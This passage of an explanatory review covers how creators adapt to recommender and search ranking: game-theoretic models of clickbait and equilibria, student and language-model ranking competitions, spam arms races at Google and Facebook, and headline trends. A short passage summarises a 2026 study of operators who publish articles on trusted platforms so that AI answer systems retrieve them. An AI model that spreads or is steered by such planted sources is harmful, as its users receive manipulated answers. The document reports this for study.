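Hron and colleagues therefore propose that platforms audit a new algorithm by computing its equilibria before they deploy it. A/B tests are bad at detecting how creators will respond, because a platform can't easily assign creators to separate versions and because creators take time to adapt. In a trial of this audit on film and music data, the predicted content again depended strongly on the amount of exploration. But the audit relies on an accurate model of creators. Creators in an exposure game know the algorithm and can give an item any numbers they like within the limit, whereas Pavel can only change his video and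 see what happens.

### Why clickbait and quality can rise together

Exposure games leave out effort, and they don't distinguish a good video from a manipulative one. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add both. Each creator decides how much quality, q, and how much gaming, g, to put into one item. A simple version of the model uses three formulas:

engagement = q + g

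cost to the creator = q + γg

value to the viewer = q − g/t + α

The cost of gaming, γ, is below 1, so gaming raises engagement at a lower cost than quality does. The viewer's tolerance for gaming is t, and an item made with no effort has value α. The platform shows the most engaging item among those whose value is at least zero, because the viewer would refuse items with negative value. The creator of the item shown gains 1.

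Take t = 1 and α = 0.5, and suppose that gaming is free. Pavel could get an engagement of 1.5 from a video with a quality of 1.5 and no gaming, at a cost of 1.5. A video with a quality of 0.5 and gaming of 1 would get the same engagement at a cost of only 0.5. He can't replace any more of the quality with gaming, because the video's value to the viewer is already zero. For an engagement of 2.1, his cheapest combination is a quality of 0.8 and gaming of 1.3. More engaging videos have more of both, because Pavel needs the extra quality to make viewers put up with the extra gaming.

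No fixed choice is safe, because a rival can beat it by adding a little more of each. In equilibrium, creators choose their level of effort at random, and competition raises effort until the chance of winning only just covers the cost. Winning is worth 1, so no creator chooses a level of effort that costs more than that.

Now suppose that each unit of gaming costs 0.5. A creator who spends the full 1 can afford a quality of 0.5 and gaming of 1, because half the money goes on gaming. When gaming was free, the same budget paid for a quality of 1 and gaming of 1.5. The table shows averages for the video that the viewer sees when two creators compete.

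| How the platform chooses | Cost of gaming | Quality | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| By engagement | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| By engagement | 1.1 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| By quality | any | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| At random | any | 0 | 0.5 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that in this version, average quality falls steadily as γ rises towards 1, provided all viewers are equally tolerant. They suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. The last column is a reason to be careful with that advice. When gaming takes no effort, viewers see much higher quality but don't benefit from it, because the gaming cancels it out. If gaming takes more effort than improving quality, a case the theorem doesn't cover, creators stop gaming, quality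 recovers, and viewers do as well as they would under a ranking by quality.

Random choice does better for viewers than most of the engagement rankings in the table. It gives creators no reason to make an effort, so viewers get the 0.5 that an effortless video is worth. Under engagement ranking, creators compete until nearly all of that value is gone. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking always does worse for viewers than random choice if viewers are equally tolerant and an effortless video has some value. If an effortless video is worth nothing or less, both leave viewers with zero. When viewers differ in tolerance, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random choice, and the researchers construct cases of each in a variant of the model with two groups of viewers.

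Differences in viewers' tolerance can even make ranking by engagement bad at producing engagement. If viewers fall into many groups with very different tolerances, a creator can realistically compete for only one group at a time, and so has little to gain and puts in little effort. Immorlica and colleagues construct such a case, in which ranking by quality gets more engagement than ranking by engagement.

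They also looked for the link between quality and gaming in an existing survey, in which 1,730 people answered questions about tweets from their own Twitter feeds. They used how angry the reader thought the author was, on a scale from 0 to 4, as a proxy for gaming, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. For non-political tweets alone, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.004, and the second is indistinguishable from zero.

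A clearly negative correlation would have counted against the model, but a weak positive one does little to confirm it, because simpler explanations predict the same thing. Likes are a form of engagement, so if anger attracts likes, the two will be correlated even when every tweet took the same effort. Subject matter may also contribute. In the engagement-ranked feeds, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political tweets (0.09) or non-political ones (0.05) separately, as we would expect if political tweets were both angrier and better liked. A correlation also can't show that authors raised quality to get away with more gaming. To test that, researchers would need to measure quality by something other than engagement, such as the time an author spent checking facts, and see whether it changed when gaming became easier or harder.

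### When creators stop changing

Even if a game has an equilibrium, the players may never reach it. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) models authors who each write one document on one topic, and who write better on some topics than others. The search engine shows only the best document on each topic, following the common principle of ranking documents by probable relevance. One at a time, authors switch to topics that would bring them more readers. The paper proves that this switching always stops at an equilibrium, whatever order the authors move in.

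In their proof, Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the authors' choices repeat in a cycle and derive a contradiction, starting with the most popular topic. An author who has the single best document on that topic never leaves it, because no other topic has more readers. The best quality on the topic therefore never falls, and it can't rise either, because a cycle has to return to its starting point. A similar argument applies to each less popular topic in turn. Only the number of authors tied for best could still vary, but that would require an endless chain of topics, each more rewarding to authors than the last, which is impossible with a finite number of topics.

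The authors may still settle into a poor equilibrium. In the paper's example, three topics attract 50%, 30% and 20% of searches. One author writes on the most popular topic. The other could write a document of quality 0.8 on the least popular topic or 0.4 on the middle one. If she wants as many readers as possible, she writes the weaker document on the middle topic. If she wants clicks, which in the model also depend on quality, she does better with the least popular topic, because 0.2 × 0.8 is more than 0.3 × 0.4.

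The guarantee fails if the search engine divides readers among documents in proportion to their scores. Ben-Porat and colleagues construct a cycle with four authors and three topics, illustrated here with invented numbers. Knives attract 51% of readers, pans 24.6% and ovens 24.4%. Ana writes only about knives, with a quality of 1. Pavel's quality is 1 on knives and 0.9 on pans, Carl's is 0.9 on knives and 0.3 on ovens, and Dina's is 0.3 on pans and 0.9 on ovens. At the start, Dina writes about pans and the other three write about knives.

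| Move | Share of readers before | Share of readers after |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel goes from knives to pans | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Carl goes from knives to ovens | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Dina goes from pans to ovens | 6.2% | 18.3% |
| Pavel goes from pans to knives | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Carl goes from ovens to knives | 6.1% | 15.8% |
| Dina goes from ovens to pans | 24.4% | 24.6% |

Each move gained readers for the writer who made it, yet everyone is back where they started. In one of the game's pure equilibria, Ana and Carl write about knives, Pavel about pans and Dina about ovens. The writers could repeat their cycle forever without reaching it, but the cycle is easily broken. If Carl didn't think an extra 0.2 percentage points was worth a move, Dina would switch to ovens and nobody would want to move again.

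Showing only the best document can also fail to produce stability when changing a document carries a penalty. In *The Search for Stability*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) model authors who each have an original document and incur a larger penalty the further they move from it. Suppose two authors start with the same document, far from what searchers want. If one moves slightly closer, she gets all the readers. The other then moves slightly closer still, and they keep overtaking each other until one can no longer gain by continuing. She returns to her original document. Her rival no longer needs to be so far ahead and moves most of the way back too, and the race starts again. Madmon and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists if the penalty for going all the way to what searchers want would exceed half the value of the whole readership. The creators in the clickbait model randomise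 for much the same reason.

Madmon and colleagues propose a linear ranking, in which an author's share of readers depends on how much closer their document is to what searchers want than their rivals' documents are on average. An author's best document then doesn't depend on what the others write, so if authors keep improving their documents step by step, they always converge. But the shares have to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how strongly the ranking can reward relevance when there are many authors. With one natural measure of distance and a cost weight of 1, two authors each move a third of the way towards what searchers want, while ten each move only an eleventh. Madmon and colleagues also tried a ranking with a temperature, like the one in exposure games. Under that ranking, authors' changes can cycle in theory, but they nearly always settled in the simulations.

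Stability is harder to achieve when one document has to compete on several queries at once. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024) models creators who divide a document's space among several queries. A document's score on a query rises as the query's share of the space increases to a peak p, then falls. With two creators and three queries, a pure equilibrium exists only if p is at most one half.

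It's easy to see why a peak at 60% rules one out. Whatever mix one author chooses, the other can win two of the three queries by giving slightly more space to the two that the first author covers least. As on the clock face, they can't both win two out of three. With n authors and a larger number of queries, m, the condition is

p ≤ 1/(2m/n − 1),

with the bottom of the fraction rounded up to a whole number. If there are at least as many authors as queries, a pure equilibrium always exists. Even then, authors have to find it. With two authors, three queries and a peak at exactly one half, Nachimovsky and Raiber give a sequence in which each author keeps making the best possible reply and the two of them never settle.

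### Students who compete for rank

Researchers have tested some of this in competitions between students on information retrieval courses. Each student gets a query and an example of a relevant document, then writes a document of up to 150 words. After each round, students see the ranking and everyone's documents, but not the ranking rule, and can revise what they wrote. High ranks earn bonus points towards the course grade. Raifer and colleagues ran the first of these competitions in 2017 and found that students tended to copy whatever had ranked highly.

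In *Driving the Herd*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) tested whether a search engine could steer the copying. They ran 240 five-round competitions with 100 students, two in each competition. The other documents in each ranking came from the 2017 competition or from the researchers, but the students believed they were competing against other people. In some competitions, the researchers put a document of their own at the top of the ranking regardless of its score.

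One set of planted documents avoided the words in the query. The one for "barbados", for instance, called the island Bimshire. The students knew that search engines reward query words, and in the competitions without planted documents they used more of these words as the rounds went on. With these planted documents at the top, they used fewer, but they began to put some back in the last round or two. Goren and Tennenholtz think they did so because the real ranking rule still rewarded query words, so students who had dropped them failed to rise or even lost places.

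The same thing happened with length. When the planted documents averaged about 30 words, students shortened theirs sharply for four rounds and then lengthened them slightly in the fifth. When the planted documents were irrelevant to what the searcher wanted, the students' documents became less relevant too.

The comparison with other competitions on the same queries is good evidence that the planted documents caused these changes. The explanation for the late reversal is less certain because nobody varied what students knew about the rule, and five rounds were too few to show whether the reversal would have been complete. But the early rounds are a clear case of herding, in which people with little information copy someone who seems to have done well. The herding was not an equilibrium, since a student could probably have ranked higher by keeping the query words that others were dropping.

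To study several queries, Nachimovsky and Raiber ran ten-round competitions with 84 students. Each document competed on three queries about the same topic, against documents written by other students and by bots. Some competitions used a ranking rule that combined nine features of a document, such as its length and use of query words, and others used a neural network. Students could use AI writing tools in half of the competitions.

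The students copied again. Over the four rounds before a document won, it had usually become more like the winning documents. The winning documents also kept changing, unlike those in the 2017 competition, where each document competed on a single query. This fits the theory that competition is harder to settle when documents compete on several queries, though the ranking rules didn't have the single peak that the theorem assumes. A simpler explanation, which Nachimovsky and Raiber also mention, is that a student who has won one query still has a reason to edit for the other two. Winning only some of the queries was especially common under the neural ranking, where fewer than 9% of winning documents won all three, compared with about two thirds under the other rule.

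The students also shared 44 of the prompts they had given to AI tools. Of these, 24 included at least one winning document from the previous round, and only three mentioned how the competition awarded points. In one of those three, the student reasoned that doing well on two of the three queries was enough, because the bonus depended on a document's median rank across them. Most of the other students seem to have been reacting to what had already won rather than anticipating, as this student did, what the rule would reward.

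### Language models that compete for rank

*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky et al., 2025) replaced the students with small language models, which can play many more rounds. In each game, four or five copies of one model, each with a different persona such as an English teacher or a professional editor, competed for 30 rounds. The paper compared some of these games with a seven-round student competition.

The models copied winners too, and their documents were less varied than the students'. In four-player games, an average of 3.6 or 3.75 documents per round were distinct, depending on the prompt, compared with 3.8 among the students. Copying was much more common in five-player games with Google's Gemma 2, where only about half the documents were distinct. Telling a model not to copy produced more distinct documents, but they were slightly less relevant and of slightly lower quality.

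Over the 30 rounds, the models changed their documents less and less. That isn't enough to show that they reached an equilibrium, especially since their prompts included an instruction to stay close to their original documents. The choice of language model also affected the competitions more than the choice of ranking rule did. That would be surprising if the documents had reached an equilibrium determined by the ranking, unless the ranking had several equilibria and different models reached different ones.

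A more direct test is to change one document, leave the rest alone and see whether its rank improves. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2020) comes very close to this, using a program that replaces one sentence in a document with a sentence from a higher-ranked one. Goren and Tennenholtz applied the program to documents that had come second to fifth in the seventh round of the 2017 student competition, and ranked each edited document against the other students' round-eight documents. Left unedited, the documents would have had an average rank of 3.25. The students' own revisions averaged 3.33, and the program's averaged 2.67.

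After seven rounds, replacing a single sentence could still raise a document by more than half a place on average, so the students had not reached an equilibrium. The program had an advantage, however, because it had learned from sixth-round data how such swaps affected the ranking. The test also left out the penalties for poor writing that the students had faced, although human judges rated 98% of the edited documents as good quality.

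The evidence about language models is less direct. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of documents to make them more likely to write the higher-ranked one. The trained models consistently outranked models that were only prompted, even under ranking rules they hadn't trained on. This suggests that the prompted models had been missing changes that would have helped them. But the trained models started from fresh documents, not from the point where the prompted models in the 30-round games had levelled off.

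No competition has therefore shown an equilibrium in which no author could gain by changing only their own document, and the sentence-swapping test is good evidence against one. Copying may still be sensible for authors who don't know which document the ranking rule would score highest. Raifer and colleagues proved that, in this case, copying the last winner limits their worst-case regret. If every author reasons this way, copying is an equilibrium in a weaker sense, in which an author could still do better with a different document. This reasoning also depends on the last winner having won under the real rule, which wasn't true of the documents that Goren and Tennenholtz planted.

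Professional creators have much longer than ten rounds to learn, and more at stake than a course grade. They also have audiences, which the students in the competitions did not. A creator who dropped half the useful information from a document might therefore lose subscribers before finding out whether the ranking had rewarded the change.

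## Cycles of ranking changes and countermoves

The ranking rule stayed fixed in the student competitions, but real platforms change their rules when they dislike how creators have adapted to them, and creators then adapt again. These changes can form a cycle, which returns to an earlier state, or an arms race, in which both sides keep responding to each other without going back. A trend is a steady movement in one direction, and it can occur when only one side changes.

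Suppose a search engine is fighting people who fill the web with worthless reviews of kitchen knives. The table gives two invented histories.

| Period | Spam in the top results | In a cycle | In an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Spammers pad pages with filler | Spammers pad pages with filler |
| 2 | 4% | The engine penalises filler | The engine penalises filler |
| 3 | 10% | Spammers switch to short lists | Spammers switch to short lists |
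| 4 | 4% | The engine penalises lists and drops the penalty on filler | The engine penalises lists and keeps the penalty on filler |
| 5 | 10% | Spammers go back to filler | Spammers post links on other people's forums |

A chart of the amount of spam would look the same in both histories, so a researcher also needs a record of both sides' moves to tell them apart. The best test would be to rank old pages under a later rule. If the filler pages from period 1 rank well again under the rule of period 5, the engine is back where it started. If they still rank badly, the spammers must have found something new. In a trend, the amount of spam would keep rising or falling through the updates instead of swinging with them.

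For a cycle to happen, the engine has to drop a defence that worked. Engineers might remove the penalty because it also lowers the ranking of honest long reviews, which are the only pages it still affects once spammers have abandoned filler. Retraining can also remove the penalty without anyone deciding to. If a model trains only on recent pages and recent spam contains no filler, its training data contains no evidence that filler is a sign of spam. (The weight in the promotion example alternated for a similar reason, since the platform used only its latest measurement.) Engineers can leave a handwritten rule in place, so whether a cycle happens depends partly on whether engineers wrote the defence or the model learned it.

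### A year of searches for product reviews

Search engines, like personalised feeds, choose which items people see, although users first tell them what they want by typing a query. The owners of those items earn more when they rank higher, so they have as much reason as video creators to study the ranking. Search is also easier for outsiders to observe. A researcher can send the same query every fortnight and get roughly the results that other people get, but can't check strangers' feeds this way.

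In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They saved the top 20 results for each query on 24 August 2022, and then about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy-focused service that passes them on. DuckDuckGo's results were so similar to Bing's that the study in effect compares two engines.

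Many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission on sales, so the owner has a reason to attract as many readers as possible whether or not the review is good. To look for spam, two of the researchers sorted the sites that appeared most often by hand. They classed a site as review spam if it consisted of product lists that looked machine-generated, and as a review farm if it produced low-effort reviews in bulk along with some superficial articles. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and chose the more favorable class when they disagreed. For the millions of individual results, the researchers used features a program could count, such as affiliate links and how often a page repeats its words.

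Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google and 42% of those from Bing, compared with 2.35% of pages in a large web collection. Much of that gap comes from the queries, which ask for reviews. But when a simple research search engine searched that collection with the same queries, only 18% of the pages it returned had affiliate links. Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average, although neither feature could predict a particular page's rank.

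After Google's updates, review spam sites often vanished from its results, either immediately or within the two weeks an update usually takes to roll out. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped after September 2022, dipped after an update in February 2023, and dipped slightly after another in April. Between updates, pages with affiliate links slowly recovered. Bevendorff and colleagues thought it most likely that search engines and spammers were going through "repeated breathing patterns" as each adjusted to the other, rather than the engines losing to spam or beating it.

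Bing provides a partial check on whether Google's updates caused the drops. In autumn 2022, while the measure was falling on Google, it kept rising on Bing until about January, so a change across the whole web is a less likely explanation. But Google's updates can also affect Bing's results by putting spam sites out of business. The measure fell by almost 70% on Bing between February and August 2023, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against spam itself or had benefited from Google's efforts.

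The timing is also imprecise. The biggest drop followed two updates in late August and September 2022, when the researchers were not collecting data. Google made eleven substantial updates over the period, about one every five weeks, so a recovery had little time to develop before the next update. The single year of data includes only one Christmas shopping season, which could account for some of the rise on Bing.

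Even if the timing were perfect, these swings would fit either history in the knife-review table. Most of the spam sites were defunct by the end of the study, so the spam that came back was largely on different sites. The researchers didn't track whether the new sites used the old tactics. Despite the swings, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the start. The text in all three engines' results grew steadily more repetitive, and the updates didn't reverse this trend.

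Google replied that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and didn't reflect the billions of other queries it handles, according to Gizmodo's *You're Not Imagining It*. The company added that the study had found Google improving and ahead of its competitors. Both points are fair. Bevendorff and colleagues chose product reviews because they considered them especially vulnerable, so the findings may not apply to other searches. But product reviews are a good place to look for countermoves because people can make money from them.

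It's hard to tell from outside how much of Google's ranking changes came from a model learning. The study gives the dates of Google's updates, which engineers presumably decided on, but the ranking model may also have been retrained between them. Some sites began as seemingly legitimate review pages and later switched to mass-produced spam. If an owner built up a site's standing in order to exploit it later, they were anticipating how the ranking would treat it. But some of these sites had probably changed owners or been hijacked, so the original owners needn't have planned the switch.

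### Spam on borrowed sites

The spammers' later moves look more like an arms race. Between May and November 2023, Google raised the ranking of forum posts and other material by ordinary users. In *'It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen in my 14-year career'* (Confino, 2024), Lily Ray, a search marketing executive, said that spammers had responded by putting their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and Google Docs. Others rented space on well-known websites, whose good standing then raised the spam's ranking.

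Google banned this second tactic in March 2024. Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected site to publish its content. The European Commission has since opened an investigation into the policy, and Google calls the investigation misguided. A penalty on rented pages can also cost publishers income, so outside pressure could lead a platform to drop a defence that worked. That would be a step towards a cycle, but Google is defending the policy.

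Anyone who rents space on a trusted site pays before the page has ranked well, so they are acting on a forecast, perhaps based on seeing other people's rented pages do well. It's unclear whether the spammers behind the forum links acted on news of the update or after noticing forum posts climb in the rankings. Dated spam from the first days of the change would help settle this.

Some operators now want to influence the answers that AI systems write from web pages. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of one such network, explains that the operators' articles only have to be among the pages the system retrieves, so they can publish on platforms that the system already treats as reliable. It contrasts this with older search spam, which usually needed websites that the spammers owned or had hacked. The newer tactic resembles renting space on a respected site, but it targets a different system, so it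 is not necessarily a response to Google's ban.

Bevendorff and colleagues' measurements stop in September 2023, and later studies have measured other things. In a companion study of YouTube product reviews, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) classed at least a third of the videos they retrieved as spam or low quality. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a period in which Google made three broad updates to its ranking and two aimed at spam. The average quality of the sites in the results improved slightly, and the updates seem to have had no large effect on it. Quality could still have changed a lot for some queries without moving the average much.

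That paper also examines the banners Google used to show to warn people about low-quality results. The researchers repeated 301 queries that had produced a banner about every four and a half hours for two weeks. The banners came and went even over such short periods. If individual sites' rankings fluctuate in the same way, a researcher who checks them once every two weeks could mistake a fluctuation for a countermove. Averages over thousands of queries, like those of Bevendorff and colleagues, are much less affected.

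According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), Google ran one spam update from 18 to 21 August 2026 and started another on 24 September. So the contest hasn't settled, but update dates alone can't show whether earlier ranking changes or countermoves have recurred.

### Facebook's clickbait updates

Facebook employees described the company's sequence of ranking changes in a series of posts. In 2014, its feed favoured posts that drew many clicks. This helped clickbait, headlines that attract clicks by withholding or exaggerating what a story contains. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, reported that survey respondents preferred informative headlines 80% of the time. Facebook therefore began to rank a post lower if people came straight back after clicking its link, or if it got many clicks but few likes or comments.

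Both signals depend on what readers do after they click, so a headline that hid the point of a story could still do well if the story held their attention. In August 2016, Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that the earlier update had helped but that Pages, the accounts publishers use, were still relying on clickbait. Facebook now used the wording of headlines as a signal. Staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines, and a system learned which phrases were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere. Facebook then lowered the ranking of links from Pages and websites that consistently used such headlines.

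A publisher could get round that by inventing new phrases, or by mixing in enough plain headlines to avoid looking like a consistent source of clickbait. In May 2017, Facebook began to judge individual posts as well. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) also announced separate signals for headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate it, because the company had found it could detect each kind better separately. During 2018, Facebook extended the demotions to ten more languages.

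The three posts show the company changing its ranking, but not publishers adapting in response, so they don't establish an arms race. Clickbait that survived the 2014 update may have been the same clickbait as before, which the first signals had never caught. Babu and colleagues give precision as the reason for judging individual posts, and don't claim that publishers had started mixing their headlines. The company could have written much the same posts if it had kept improving its detector while publishers changed nothing. The posts also don't report how much clickbait there was before and after each update, so they can't establish a cycle either.

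By Facebook's account, its staff did most of the learning. They heard complaints, chose a new signal and labelled the examples, and the model learned clickbait phrases from those labels. Retraining on clicks alone wouldn't have corrected the problem, because clickbait scored well on clicks.

The announcements also gave publishers a chance to adjust before the changes took effect. Peysakhovich and Hendrix said the 2016 change would arrive "in the coming weeks" and told Pages that the demotion would end if they stopped posting clickbait. Daily headline data from that August could show how many publishers cut back on clickbait before the demotion began.

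Rony, Hassan and Yousuf (2017), in *Diving Deep into Clickbaits*, measured how common clickbait was on Facebook in 2014–2016, using a program that judged headlines by their wording. It labelled 33.5% of posts by mainstream American media, including lifestyle and entertainment channels, as clickbait. The rate for newspapers alone was 24%. Because these figures combine all three years, they can't show whether clickbait fell after a ranking update and then came back.

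There is better evidence of a recovery after a related change. In December 2017, Facebook began to demote engagement bait, such as pleas for likes or shares. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which hadn't changed its ranking. Facebook's referrals fell by about 14% relative to Twitter's, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The drop was concentrated among the newest quarter of the sites. Sites good at search optimisation seemed to recover by January, while the others showed no sign of recovery.

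Chiou and Tucker suggest that the skilled sites found either an equally effective substitute for engagement bait or another way to game the ranking. Nobody examined the sites' posts, so the recovery could be a countermove or an honest improvement. The data are also monthly, and the ranking changed on 18 December, so more than half of the December figure predates the change. Facebook changed its ranking again in January 2018, which leaves little time to observe a response to the first change.

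### Two decades of headlines

*The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) found that the typical features of clickbait mostly became more common across the news industry. If ranking changes had driven clickbait through full cycles, those features should have risen and then fallen. The study analysed about 40 million English-language headlines. About 9 million came from two decades of coverage by four outlets, including the New York Times and the Guardian, and the other 30 million came from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010.

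The researchers counted features that earlier studies had linked to clickbait or to getting more clicks. Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word a year, or five words over twenty years. They became more likely to be negative and to contain a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why". In 2000, about half of New York Times headlines were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but that share has since fallen sharply. On many of these measures, news headlines became less like the titles of scientific papers and more like the headlines of Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait.

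The shift appeared in outlets with different politics and across different sections of the New York Times, and it was about as strong in high-quality outlets as in lower-quality ones. This makes it hard to attribute to a few tabloids or to a change in what newspapers cover.

Only one feature appeared to reverse. Full-sentence headlines in the larger collection became more common until 2018 and then less common, but the mix of outlets in that collection changed from year to year. When Nickl and colleagues kept only outlets with a steady supply of headlines, the proportion of full sentences kept rising, so a changing sample can make a continuing rise look like part of a cycle.

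Upworthy's stories spread widely on Facebook in 2013, when the ranking favoured clicks, and its business faltered after Facebook gave more weight to likes, comments and reading time. The change apparently hurt Upworthy badly without reversing the headline style Upworthy had made famous. But Nickl and colleagues didn't test whether headlines responded to particular updates, and a small dip on Facebook might not show up in yearly averages for the whole industry.

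Clickbait can also rise and fall without any change in the ranking. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), at a Swedish business school, describes a study in which Facebook users interacted more with a news outlet as its share of clickbait rose to 21%, and less beyond that. On Twitter the limit was 6%. Outlets kept experimenting to find the limit. An outlet that exceeded it and then cut back would be responding to its readers, but would look as though it were responding to the platform.

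The headline study can't show how much of the trend, if any, came from ranking. Online headlines have more room than printed ones, and written language may have become more informal generally. Nickl and colleagues cite an experiment in which journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, although this didn't bring more clicks. Those journalists may have mistakenly believed that longer headlines work better, or they may have been following a fashion.

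Publishers did the learning here. Some of it was deliberate, since both Upworthy and the New York Times have tested several headlines for a story to see which did best. An editor who uses the winner is reacting to a reward. Other editors may have copied headlines they saw everywhere without knowing why they worked. In Max Planck Society's *Journalism*, a press release about the study, Nickl attributes the changes to cultural selection rather than individual editorial decisions. That is plausible, but word counts can't show whether an editor copied without thinking or had studied the figures.

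A trend like this can arise without any countermoves by a platform. *CHASE* (2026) simulates creators who repeatedly rewrite documents to include features associated with a high rank, while the language model that ranks them stays the same. Over 20 rounds, the rankings came to reflect quality less closely. Real platforms do change their rankings, but if each change penalises only the most blatant clickbait, milder versions can keep spreading.

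### How much evidence of cycles is left

None of these cases documents a full cycle. The product-review study comes closest, because spam on a live service fell and partly recovered more than once. This is good evidence that an update's gains can be temporary. But these were changes in the amount of spam, and what is known about spammers' tactics since then suggests an arms race.

Cycles may still be common inside platforms, where a model retrains every few hours and outsiders see only the announced changes. A swing that lasted a day would not show up in search results collected every two weeks, let alone in yearly averages of headlines. Platforms could look for such swings in their own logs if they keep old versions of the model to replay.

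For search, outsiders could already do part of the work. Bevendorff and colleagues archived the pages behind their results, so someone could compare the spam that Google removed in one update with the spam that had appeared by the next. If the later pages used tactics that Google had already driven out, that would be partial evidence for a cycle. Google would have to supply the rest by running the old pages through its later rankings to see whether they would have done well again.

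## Policies that confirm themselves and policies that change people

A recommender can also stop changing because it never gathers the data that would reveal its errors. Suppose it estimates that Ruth would watch 10% of knife videos and 5% of soup recipes. The first estimate is right, but she would watch 30% of the recipes. The recommender shows her only knife videos, and she watches 10% of them, as predicted. Each retraining adds more data about knives and none about soup.

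Such a policy is **self-confirming**. Its predictions match all the data it gathers, but the platform would choose a different policy if it had data on what this one leaves out. In the promotion example, the policy became self-confirming when the platform cut the weight on long videos to zero and could no longer measure their payoff. The lasting errors are mostly underestimates. If the recommender had overestimated Ruth's interest in soup, it would have shown her recipes, and the data would soon have corrected the estimate.

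Strategic viewers can leave much the same record. Ruth might like soup recipes just as much but skip every one she sees because she thinks watching one would fill her feed with them. After twenty skips, the recommender stops showing them. If she is right about how it would respond, neither she nor the platform can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. In the self-confirming case, the recommender may have shown her only two recipes and stopped after she skipped both, which would happen about half the time (0.7 × 0.7). From then on, the two logs look the same, with plenty of knife videos and no soup recipes.

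Showing Ruth more recipes would distinguish the two explanations. If the policy was self-confirming, she would watch about 30% of them, and retraining would correct the estimate. If she was acting strategically, she would keep skipping them until she trusted that watching one wouldn't fill her feed with recipes. Exploration therefore fixes only the first problem. To fix the second, the platform would have to react less strongly to a single view, and viewers would have to notice the change.

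A viewer may also click less to protect her opinions rather than her feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this behaviour. In the model, clicking pulls a viewer's opinion towards the recommended item. If she doesn't click, her opinion drifts back towards where it started, although friends who keep clicking can still pull it away. Whenever her opinion has moved further than she will tolerate, she divides her chance of clicking by a fixed number. If that number is 2, a chance of 80% falls to 40%, then 20%. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that her chance of clicking tends to zero if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her starting opinion. They tested the model in simulations, not on people, but it is another reason to interpret click logs carefully, because a platform would see the same falling click rate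 if she had lost interest.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

In the sleep-reminder campaign, a platform disturbed a policy that may have been self-confirming. Luo and colleagues report that the reminder clips featured 28 celebrities, mostly actors and singers, urging viewers to go to bed, and generally ran for less than thirty seconds. From 29 April to 6 May, when one of the randomly chosen users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed amount to the score of every reminder clip until one had appeared in that person's feed. The campaign therefore directly changed at most one recommendation per person.

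The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day. About 18% of the campaign group had a reminder clip in their feeds, compared with 2% of the control group.

The overall rises of 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in total use are therefore averages that include the four fifths of the group who never got a clip. For people who got one because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. That percentage is probably too high, because its baseline includes people who never open the app at night. Only people who do open it then could get the boost, so their usual late-night use was almost certainly above that baseline.

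About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and among these people the two groups used the app equally, as we'd expect if the boost worked as designed. There is also weak evidence that the reminders reduced late-night use for a few people. Among users who hadn't been up late in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group, though the difference is only marginally significant.

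The effect outlasted the boost. The table shows how much more the campaign group used the app. (The weekly method gives slightly lower figures for the campaign itself than the daily one.)

| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | no significant difference |

The late-night effect is clear in all eight later weeks. The lasting effect on total use is much less certain, because no weekly estimate after the campaign is much more than two standard errors from zero.

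### Did the algorithm discover an old taste or did viewers acquire a new one?

Luo and colleagues explain the persistence with their "inaction zone", the range in which evidence is too weak to justify changing the policy. Their model describes a viewer's taste for celebrity content and the amount in her feed as numbers between 0 and 1. The match between them is

1 − (taste − amount)².

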